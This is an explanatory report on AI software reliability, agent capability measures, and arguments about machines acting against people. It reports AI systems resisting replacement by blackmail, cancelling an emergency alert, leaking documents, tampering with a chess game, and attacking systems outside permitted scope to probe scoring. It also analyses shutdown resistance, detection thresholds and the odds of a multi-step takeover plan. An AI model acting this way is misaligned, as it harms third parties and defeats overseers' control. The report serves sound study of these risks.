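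His figures for programming itself support Lanier's case more than his own. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every year. Over 25 years, that makes programmers about 18 times as productive and multiplies the computing power per dollar by about 33 million. He based the estimate on his own teams, where three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years before, a gain of very roughly twelvefold. Doubling every six years gives about a threefold gain over a decade, well short of the tenfold gain that Brooks thought no single invention would bring. The three men largely agreed about how quickly people were getting better at writing programs.

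The 2005 book has a stronger example of progress. Between 1945 and 1985, better methods cut the number of calculations needed to solve one standard kind of physics equation by a factor of 300,000, not counting the gains from faster machines. But mathematicians could state this problem exactly, and solving it faster does not help anyone decide what a payroll program should do about sick leave.

Kurzweil argued mainly that people could copy the software of intelligence from the brain instead of inventing it. Brain scanning was improving exponentially, and researchers had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. In 2001 he expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and in 2005 he shortened that to twenty.

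AI Impacts, a research group that studies predictions about AI, objects that the book's argument implies fast progress in software but doesn't measure that progress in years or compare it with progress in hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time. The group traces the dispute to disagreement about how fast people are coming to understand the brain. Settling it would require better measurements.

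Kurzweil expected AI to come mainly from detailed models of brain regions, but nobody has finished those models, and the language models of 2026 were developed without them. He had also mentioned the approach that worked.

### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

Kurzweil used neural networks, among other methods, in his own work. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. Kurzweil wrote that such methods could produce complex behaviour their designer could not predict, and that they made a system more complex without the brittleness of hand-written logic.

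Lanier also considered neural networks. He described colleagues who hoped that Moore's Law might let one grow large enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system. He did not believe this, for the same reason he did not expect germs to turn into owls. Both men therefore knew about machine learning, but neither described what it later produced, which was networks that can write software after being trained on a large part of the internet's text.

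Kurzweil did describe the principle, using the human genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet the brain it helps to build has about 100 trillion connections. The genome specifies how the brain grows, and experience supplies much of the rest. Similarly, programmers write a fairly short training program, and training then sets billions of numbers that none of them chose.

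Learning from examples removes a difficulty that Brooks considered essential, because nobody has to work out what distinguishes a truck from a bus or write down the rules of English. The resulting program also degrades gradually when its input is flawed. For example, a person can misspell half the words in a question to a chatbot and usually still get a sensible answer.

It also links progress in hardware to progress in software, which Lanier's argument treats as separate. Faster computers did not help programmers in 2000 think, but they do let developers train larger networks on more examples, which generally makes the networks better. Lanier allowed for something like this when he wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's Law could outrun the problems of software without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Machine learning on this scale is a good candidate for one.

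The new difficulty is behaviour that nobody specified. Suppose an office trains a spam filter on its own mail, and every message in Portuguese happens to be junk. The filter may throw away the first real message from a customer who writes in Portuguese. No programmer wrote a rule against Portuguese, so there is no line of code to delete. The office has to notice the problem, add examples of legitimate Portuguese mail and retrain the filter, which may change how it treats other messages.

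Testing is also harder. The fault in the Therac-25 was in code that an expert could read once people knew to look. With a large neural network, testers mostly have to try inputs and check the outputs, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Developers also still face Brooks's problem of specification, in a different form. They no longer have to describe every step, but they have to choose examples and scores that capture what they want, and they may find out only later that they left something out.

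Trained systems also depend on the older kind of software. An AI agent runs on ordinary operating systems and networks, and any of these can crash.

### Timing people to measure machines

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much these programs can do. It collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the time people need increases. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

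| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

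The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so some figures in the table are slightly too high.

The horizon grew more than 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. Moore's Law, as Lanier stated it, gives a fourfold gain over the same period. These figures measure different things, and companies also spent far more on computing in those years. Still, Lanier's complaint in 2000 that faster hardware did not bring better software no longer holds for this kind of software.

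A horizon of 16 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on METR's kind of task when the task takes a skilled person 16 hours. The model might finish in much less time, and the figure does not mean that it can do whatever a person does in two working days. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, so someone has already decided exactly what to build, which Brooks thought was the hardest part.

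METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. When a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, METR has only a handful of long ones with which to estimate where the model's success rate drops to half. A single lucky success can then move the estimate by hours. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR has to find skilled people to spend days on each. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and might be far too low.

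### One mistake in a hundred steps

A program that succeeds only half the time is too unreliable for tasks such as landing aircraft. Small chances of failure at each step add up, as they do in the robots' household chores, and an AI agent's job may have far more than ten steps.

If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the same job succeeds 90% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step to a tenth allows jobs about ten times as long with the same overall success rate, so a 1,000-step job at 99.9% per step succeeds 37% of the time.

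An agent can also reach the needed reliability by checking its work. If it makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred but notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step. This is easier in programming, where tests catch many mistakes, than in surgery, where a robot cannot undo a cut artery.

This arithmetic gives too long an 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, judging by METR's December 2025 results. On METR's older set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate on a task of *t* minutes would be 0.5^(*t*/289), which falls to 80% at about 93 minutes. METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

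So Claude Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks much more often than a constant failure rate predicts. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded on about 94% of 27-minute tasks. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in kind. If the model could not do 15% of half-hour tasks at all, and did the others as reliably as predicted, it would succeed on about 80% of them all (0.85 × 0.94). Mistakes in the tasks or their scoring would have the same effect.

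The estimates for longer tasks are less reassuring. On tasks that take a person 16 hours, a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through those two measurements, gives a success rate of about a third, while a constant failure rate gives only 10%. METR noted that the model did unusually well on longer tasks. The exact numbers are very uncertain, because METR's margin of error for the 50% horizon ran from less than two hours to more than twenty.

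The gap means that customers could depend on Claude Opus 4.5 only for rather short jobs, and that a job's length was a poor guide to whether the model would finish it. A model may finish a long task of a kind it is good at and fail a short one of another kind. Compounding a small chance of failure at each step can therefore make a long, dangerous plan look less feasible than it is.

### An attack in 32 steps

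The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network and had AI models try to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

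If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, three successes in ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The true chance of completing the attack could reasonably be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a success rate between 92% and nearly 99% per step.

The simulation was also easier to attack than many real networks. It had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that a program can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended company, but weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended one.

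An attacker with a 30% chance of success can try again after failing. If nobody notices the failures and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. Unreliability protects a target much less if failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

### Flawed tests and flat lines

Part of the apparent progress may come from bad measurements. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, with automatic tests to check a model's solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of 138 problems it audited because models often failed them, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer could therefore have failed about 82 problems, or 16% of the set.

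OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model's score can therefore be too low because of bad tests or too high because it remembered answers. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, and in September the research group Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

METR's results do not depend on SWE-bench Verified, and memorised answers are a less likely explanation for the results of the simulated attack, since the model has to find its way around a network. But all three measure performance on work with a definite end, such as passing a set of tests.

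The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at less clearly defined work in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on a set of the company's real research tasks, even while they improved on other measures. Someone who agreed with Brooks would expect roughly this result, because research seldom comes with a full specification and much of the work is deciding what to try.

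This is one person's interpretation of one company's tests of a few models, and a flat score may hide progress if nearly complete solutions get no credit. Still, it is a reason not to read METR's table as a measure of all intellectual work, because a program can become very good at doing what people specify while remaining poor at working out what they should have specified.

### Is unreliable software safer?

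Unreliable software protects people from the plans it fails to carry out, as Lanier argues, but it did not protect the Therac-25's patients or the passengers near Amsterdam. Whether better software makes people safer depends on what they use it for and how much they use it.

Very bad software does little damage because few people trust it with anything important. As it improves, people use it more. A program that fails once in 100 uses, and that people use 1,000 times a year, fails about ten times a year. If its makers reduce failures to one in 10,000, and people therefore use it a million times a year, it fails about 100 times a year, even though each use is a hundred times safer. If each failure is as harmful as before, the total harm rises too, although people may still be better off if the program replaces something worse.

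People also stop checking a program that nearly always works. The supervisor in Uber's test car was watching television, and the Army trained its Patriot crews to trust the software.

People might not wait for good software because, as Lanier himself complained, they lower their standards to make computers look clever. He wrote that Americans borrowed money they did not need because they knew it would raise the credit ratings that simple programs calculate. If people give poor programs that much influence over their finances, they may also put them in charge of things that can kill.

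Software's unreliability protects people most from a deliberate plan that has many steps and only one chance to succeed. An attack on a single company can fail several times and still succeed on the next attempt. A plan to take control from humanity would be much harder to repeat, because a failed attempt would probably alert people, who could then shut machines down or improve their defences. If each step had a 99% chance of success and no mistake could be corrected, a plan of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

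This protection would weaken quickly if machines got better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the same plan would succeed more than a third of the time. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make that improvement, because customers need an agent that runs their payroll for a year to catch its mistakes too.

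## Why a machine might act against people

A machine that never made a mistake would need a reason to harm people, and many people doubt that it could have one. *ok, who unplugged the matrix?*, a 2008 post on the blog World of Weird Things, says of robots that "they have no desires." It imagines future robots that finish a task and then sit, like the golem of Jewish legend, until someone gives them another, content to serve in return for an oil change.

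In this debate, a machine's goal is the result that its actions tend to bring about, whether or not the machine desires anything. A thermostat, for example, has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees.

### Why people fight

One objection to the idea that intelligent machines would turn on people is that a machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Evolution combined the two traits in humans because people who fought successfully for food, mates and status tended to leave more descendants. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In *We’re told to fear robots*, a book extract in Popular Science, he wrote that a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

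The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They pointed out that female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

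Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* compares AI developers to animal breeders, because they keep the friendly, obedient versions and drop the others. If that is right, machines lack our urge to fight, and people are also selecting against it.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that evolution could produce machines that resist people, even if none of them started out hostile. Companies automate because it pays, and armies give their weapons more autonomy because their rivals do. If machines can also change their own programs, some may develop a "will to survive". People will find those machines harder to switch off, so they will be the ones that remain.

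Whether selection makes machines docile or stubborn depends on who does the selecting. Developers now decide which models to copy, which supports the comparison with breeding. Warwick's process would need machines that spread faster than people could delete them, and Human Progress accepts that this would be dangerous enough to justify a ban on self-replicating AI. But breeders can select only for what they observe. If a developer rewards agents for high test scores and doesn't notice that some of them cheat, it will end up with more agents that cheat.

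Warwick weakened his case by writing about machines as if they were people. One reviewer, John Durant, objected to a passage in which the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him that it was the better player.

### Harm without hatred

Several writers of the 2000s agreed with Pinker that machines would not inherit human motives, but were still worried. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the only goal of a machine far more intelligent than people might be to serve them, with no wish to revolt, but it might also be to make as many paperclips as possible. If programmers gave it the paperclip goal by mistake, it would start turning the Earth into paperclip factories and would resist anyone who tried to change that goal.

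Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, wrote in a 2006 draft of a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that people mistakenly predict what machines will do by imagining themselves in the machine's place, as they do with other people. They often don't notice they are doing it. He cited an experiment in which psychologists told people stories about a computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, and the listeners still tended to picture it as if it were a person. Yudkowsky thought two AIs could differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia, so nobody should assume that an AI will be resentful or kind. An AI with no feelings about people might still use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

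The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the most general version of this argument at a March 2008 conference, where he said that even a chess robot could be harmful. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (*AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript, Omohundro 2009). *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

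An ordinary chess program shows the idea on a small scale. It protects its queen, although nobody made it fond of her, because it wins more games when it has her. Keeping the queen is an instrumental goal, which means a goal that is useful for reaching another one. The argument extends this from the board to the world:

1. A machine has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a machine that keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more money, energy or computers.
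3. The machine can get these things in ways that harm people.
4. Nothing in its goal or its design makes it avoid those ways.
5. Therefore it will tend to harm people who are in its way, without hating them.

Keeping the same goal is on the list because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed. Bostrom explained this by saying that a friend who tried to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you would not be much of a friend.

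Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument to LeCun in 2019 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. According to Parlons Futur, a French site that reposted the exchange, Russell stressed that the robot has "no built-in survival instinct". Suppose it delivers the coffee 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but has a 1% chance of being switched off on the way. It then succeeds 94.05% of the time (0.95 × 0.99) if it leaves the switch alone and 95% of the time if it disables the switch first, so a program that compares only its chances of delivering the coffee will disable the switch.

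The result depends on the numbers. If the time spent disabling the switch spoiled 2% of deliveries, the robot would succeed only 93.1% of the time (0.95 × 0.98) and would do better to leave the switch alone. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Does the machine have a goal?

Critics deny that computer programs have the kind of goals this argument assumes. A chess program searches through possible moves, and unplugging the computer is not one of them. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) concludes that the program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to take being unplugged into account.

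That is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's example was a poor one if he meant those. But an AI agent with a command line can do much more than move pieces. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, told several language models to win a game against a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was losing and had access to the file that recorded the position, tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts.

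Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He said this in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), when asked whether the Claude chatbot had a survival instinct.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told the magazine that survival would have to come first. To care about anything, he said, a machine would need something like a body, with parts that depend on each other and can fail. He imagined a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but overheats when it does, so it might ask to put off a job until the next day. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but Hinton's argument doesn't require the machine to care about surviving. A chess program can protect its queen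 without caring about it.

A better objection is that today's language models may not keep one goal long enough for the argument to apply. Bostrom limited his argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and noted that people might not have one. Human Progress calls current AI agents a "hot mess", unpredictable and often incoherent.

Omohundro expected machines to become more consistent as they improved themselves. A machine that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for three journeys and end up where it started. He argued that a machine that could edit its own program would remove such flaws until it acted as if it were maximising a single measure of success. This may be true, but consistency doesn't determine what the machine would do about its off switch, because a machine that always prefers to shut down when its owner asks is also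 consistent.

### Does every goal call for power?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as the argument predicts. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources to be sure of getting it.

People have many other goals, though, and can expect trouble if they rob a café. They also collect money because it helps with almost anything they might want later. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about dominance, which even animals often seek as a way to get food or mates. Mitchell herself mentioned an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the single-minded AI in these stories really describes the corporation. If he is right, this supports part of the argument, because a company can do great harm in pursuit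 of profit without hating anyone.

LeCun replied to Russell that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. That is true, and a machine with a short, easily finished job has little to gain from power. But many jobs, such as running a payroll or defending a network, have no natural end. Others require far more work than they seem to. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that consumed the whole Earth to build more computers as it tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

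Seizing resources may also be a bad way to get them. A machine that steals electricity gives its owners a reason to shut it down, whereas one that does useful work can keep running for years. In 2008 Mark Waser argued that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. That could hold while people can retaliate, but it becomes doubtful if a machine grows strong enough to ignore them.

The argument is therefore stronger in some cases than in others. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* finds both sides confused in Russell's exchange with LeCun, because whether seeking power is the best plan depends on the environment and on what earns a reward. Whether training produces a machine that finds that plan is a separate question. Omohundro's claim about "almost all goals" may be true of goals picked at random, but that is not how developers pick them.

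### Forbidding it

LeCun's main answer was that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Human Progress suggests a safeguard that reduces the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown at all.

The coffee robot shows how reliably people would have to detect resistance for such a rule to work. Let *p* be the chance that somebody switches the robot off, and *d* the chance that people detect it if it resists. Ignoring other accidents, the robot earns its reward with probability 1 − *p* if it doesn't resist and 1 − *d* if it does, so it does better by resisting whenever *d* is smaller than *p*. The rule is therefore weakest when someone has already decided to get rid of the machine. If a shutdown is 90% likely, people have to catch more than 90% of attempts to resist, whereas catching 2% is enough when the chance of a shutdown is 1%.

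People also have to define what counts as resisting shutdown. Disabling a switch obviously counts, but it is less clear whether locking the kitchen door does, or persuading the robot's owner to wait until another day. Fred Brooks's complaint that the hard part is deciding what to say applies here too.

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known attempt to forbid machines from harming people, are fictional. They require a robot not to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, to obey people unless that would break the First Law, and to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Zador and LeCun cite the First Law as a recognition that people can choose a machine's goals. People can choose those goals, but in many of Asimov's plots robots follow the laws with bad results.

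A robot can obey Asimov's First Law only if it recognises a person and predicts what will hurt them. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had not classified her as a pedestrian, so a rule against hitting pedestrians would not have saved her. A surgical robot would also need an exception that allowed it to cut patients.

The First Law's clause about inaction is worse, because a robot that took it literally would have to stop people from smoking, skiing and driving. In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy quietly take charge of humanity in order to protect it. By the definition used here, that is a threat to humanity even though nobody dies. The Third Law also gives a robot the drive for self-preservation that worried Omohundro. It ranks below the other two laws, but Human Progress would drop it altogether and make machines indifferent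 to shutdown.

Developers also cannot write a law directly into a neural network. They can train a model on examples of good behaviour or include rules in its instructions, and then test how often it follows them. A government buying autonomous weapons will not ask for Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots from harming humans.

### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. Each model played an AI agent called Alex, which handled email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American interests. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would use the affair to stop him.

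VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched the models' instructions. Some did so even without a threat to replace them, when the only trigger was a conflict of goals.

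The most extreme scenario put Kyle in a server room with dangerously little oxygen and lethal heat. An automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes the reasoning of one of them, GPT-4.5, that it should "leverage Kyle's current incapacitation to prevent the wipe" because he was acting against American interests.

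The researchers also added direct instructions not to do such things, including one not to jeopardise human safety. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing the First Law on a language model. The misbehaviour became less common but did not stop.

The obvious objection is that the scenes were contrived, as Anthropic itself said. According to Human Progress, every detail pointed towards blackmail, including the colleagues who mourned Alex as if he were a dying friend. A language model learns to continue texts, and in most stories a character who reads about an affair later uses that information.

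Reports of earlier tests often left out how researchers had set them up. Quanta Magazine investigated a story Hinton told an audience in London, about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. Transcripts of a similar test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, show that researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a document explaining how it might copy itself. The magazine concluded that a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal.

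This objection is a strong reason not to call the results a will to live, but a weaker one for rejecting the argument from instrumental goals. That argument starts with a machine that has a goal and faces an obstacle, so researchers have to supply both to test it. However, because the model had few alternatives and was given blackmail material, the results can't be used to estimate how often the same thing would happen in an ordinary office.

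Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the blackmail was only play-acting, one might expect more of it in the runs the model judged to be tests. However, the researchers did not control which runs the model judged to be real, so that judgement may not have caused the difference.

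The model may have worked out that blackmail would serve its instructions, or it may have imitated the ruthless people in its training data. If it was imitating them, its behavior should depend on how closely a situation resembles a thriller, and developers might reduce the blackmail by changing the training examples. Planning, however, should get more effective as models become more capable. Kyle would die under either explanation. Mitchell thinks the models are role-playing, but warned that a role-playing system with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects.

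### Break-ins nobody asked for

Something similar happened in real life in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

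METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

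OpenAI's agents were being tested on breaking into computers, so it is no surprise that they broke into some. But they also broke into another company's computers, which were not part of the test, apparently to find out how it was scored. Omohundro described a related fault in 2008. If a chess robot's goal is to increase the number in its record of games won, it may stop playing chess and change the number.

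On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during security tests going back to April. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). People had set up these tests wrongly, which makes the case harder to interpret. Attacking a real company after mistaking it for part of the test is different from deciding to ignore a limit, though the company suffers the same damage.

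The UK AI Security Institute later measured how often models go beyond their instructions in a full simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside those permitted, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These figures count only completed attacks, so the newer model may be more inclined to overstep or just better at completing attacks.

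### What the agents intended

None of these reports describes a death. The 2025 study involved an imaginary executive, and the real break-ins did their damage to computers.

The Hugging Face attack was deliberate in the limited sense that the agents shared information and took many steps directed at a target, unlike a robot arm that accidentally hits a worker. It was an unauthorised action, as this report uses the term, and is evidence that a machine may choose a forbidden method because the method helps with its task. It also partly answers the complaint about contrived scenes, because nobody had written Hugging Face into the scenario.

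METR's finding doesn't support the idea that the agents hated anyone, feared being switched off or wanted power. METR inferred the agents' motive from what they wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produces its behaviour. The motive would make little difference to patients if such an attack disrupted a hospital's blood tests, as the attack on Synnovis did.

The reports also do not show how far such agents would go. Breaking into a system during a hacking test is much closer to what the developers had asked for than killing someone would be. The evidence of a drive to survive would be stronger if an agent kept a copy of itself running after it had finished its task and had no further score to gain.

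## How far machines depend on people

A program that kept a copy of itself running would still need a computer and someone to pay for the electricity. People who argued about robot uprisings in 2005 and 2006 found this reassuring because batteries run out, machines break down, and somebody can always unplug them.

A machine depends on people to supply its energy, to maintain it and eventually manufacture a replacement, and to permit it to run, in the sense that those who could stop it must choose not to. These kinds of dependence are separate. A solar-powered weather station on a mountain can go for years without anyone delivering energy, but its owner can carry it away at any time. A hospital's computers need a lot of electricity and frequent repairs, yet the hospital may not dare to turn them off.

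### Batteries and bagels

Unitree's G1, a popular Chinese humanoid robot, runs for about two hours on a charge by its maker's figures, and the American company Figure claims about five hours for its Figure 03. One of Schneier's readers doubted that robots' batteries could last more than seven or eight hours, and both figures are below that.

His example of a backpack of bagels is also sound. A kilogram of bagels contains roughly 3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a kilogram of good lithium battery holds about a quarter of one. Muscles waste about three-quarters of the energy in food and electric motors waste much less, but a kilogram of bagels still yields more useful work than a kilogram of battery.

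A robot with a short battery life has to stay near a charger, but it can still work all day. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid that changes its own battery in about three minutes. Such a robot depends on the electricity grid, but it doesn't need a person to plug it in. Another of Schneier's readers expected rebellious robots to seize the refuelling stations first. They would also need the power stations, and the mines and pipelines that supply them with fuel.

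AI agents mostly run in data centres connected to the grid, so they don't depend on batteries. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. It can't move, and its owners know how to cut off its power.

### Who builds the robots

Humanoid robots could, in principle, make machines less dependent on people by taking over repair work in places designed for human hands. Chinese makers shipped 14,400 of them in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 18,000 were shipped worldwide.

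Production has grown quickly since then, but counts differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100 humanoid robots shipped and another, by Counterpoint Research, of more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's total for January to September as more than 38,000.

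Few of these robots repair anything. Counterpoint found that most of the recent growth came from parks, shops and other public places. One theme park operator expects to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still being tested.

Ordinary industrial robots already help build robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has said for more than twenty years that parts of its factory near Mount Fuji can run unattended for up to 30 days before people have to come back.

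Chip factories are highly automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers from one machine to the next, and the production floor can be nearly empty of people. But engineers have to adjust and repair the machines, and TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, employs more than 75,000 people. Its most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. To replace their own chips without people, robots would have to do the work of all these companies or find a simpler way to make chips.

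A data centre needs far fewer people, often no more than a few hundred, but it needs them constantly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while Meta was training a language model on 16,384 chips. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, or about 42 a week. At the same rate per chip, a centre with 100,000 chips would have about 260 such interruptions a week.

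Software restarted the work nearly every time, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. However, software can only route work around a broken chip, and a person still has to replace it.

### If everyone went home

Suppose every person on Earth stopped operating, fuelling and repairing machines today, but left them switched on. The times below are rough estimates, but their order is fairly clear.

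| Time | What would probably stop |
|---|---|
| Hours | Robots away from a charger, and the first coal-fired power stations |
| Days | Most large electricity grids, then the data centres that depend on them |
| Weeks or months | Isolated grids that run on water power |
| Years | Small devices with their own solar panels |

Without people to run them, coal-fired power stations would stop when their coal ran out or a conveyor belt jammed. Nuclear reactors would shut themselves down once something went wrong. Each failure would increase the load on the remaining stations, and nobody would restart the ones that had shut down. When the grid failed, a data centre would run on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators, often with a day or two of fuel.

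The chips would last much longer. Meta attributed 220 of its interruptions to faulty processors or their memory. If each had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, and half would still have been working after seven years. Some faults disappear after a restart, while a blocked cooling pipe can disable thousands of chips at once. In any case, the electricity would fail long before most of the chips did.

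Machines would stop depending on people only if they did the work of miners, lorry drivers and electricians in addition to that of programmers. In 2026 they are far from doing so.

### "You can always unplug them"

Machines depend less on people's permission. In A Dafa Disciple's Slashdot thread, one reader doubted that cutting the power would work, because machines might have backup batteries, and planned to add an insulated cable cutter to his survival kit.

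Cutting the cables would stop a computer that has backup power, but people install backup power because they need the computer to keep running. When criminals disabled the computers at Synnovis, they in effect shut down a blood-testing service that London's hospitals depended on.

People may also resist losing a machine that nobody's life depends on. When Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions, stopped working on 10 June 2025, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number per hour, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. During such outages, many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. These were enthusiasts, not typical users, but a third of the 2,028 people in a British survey for the same report had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

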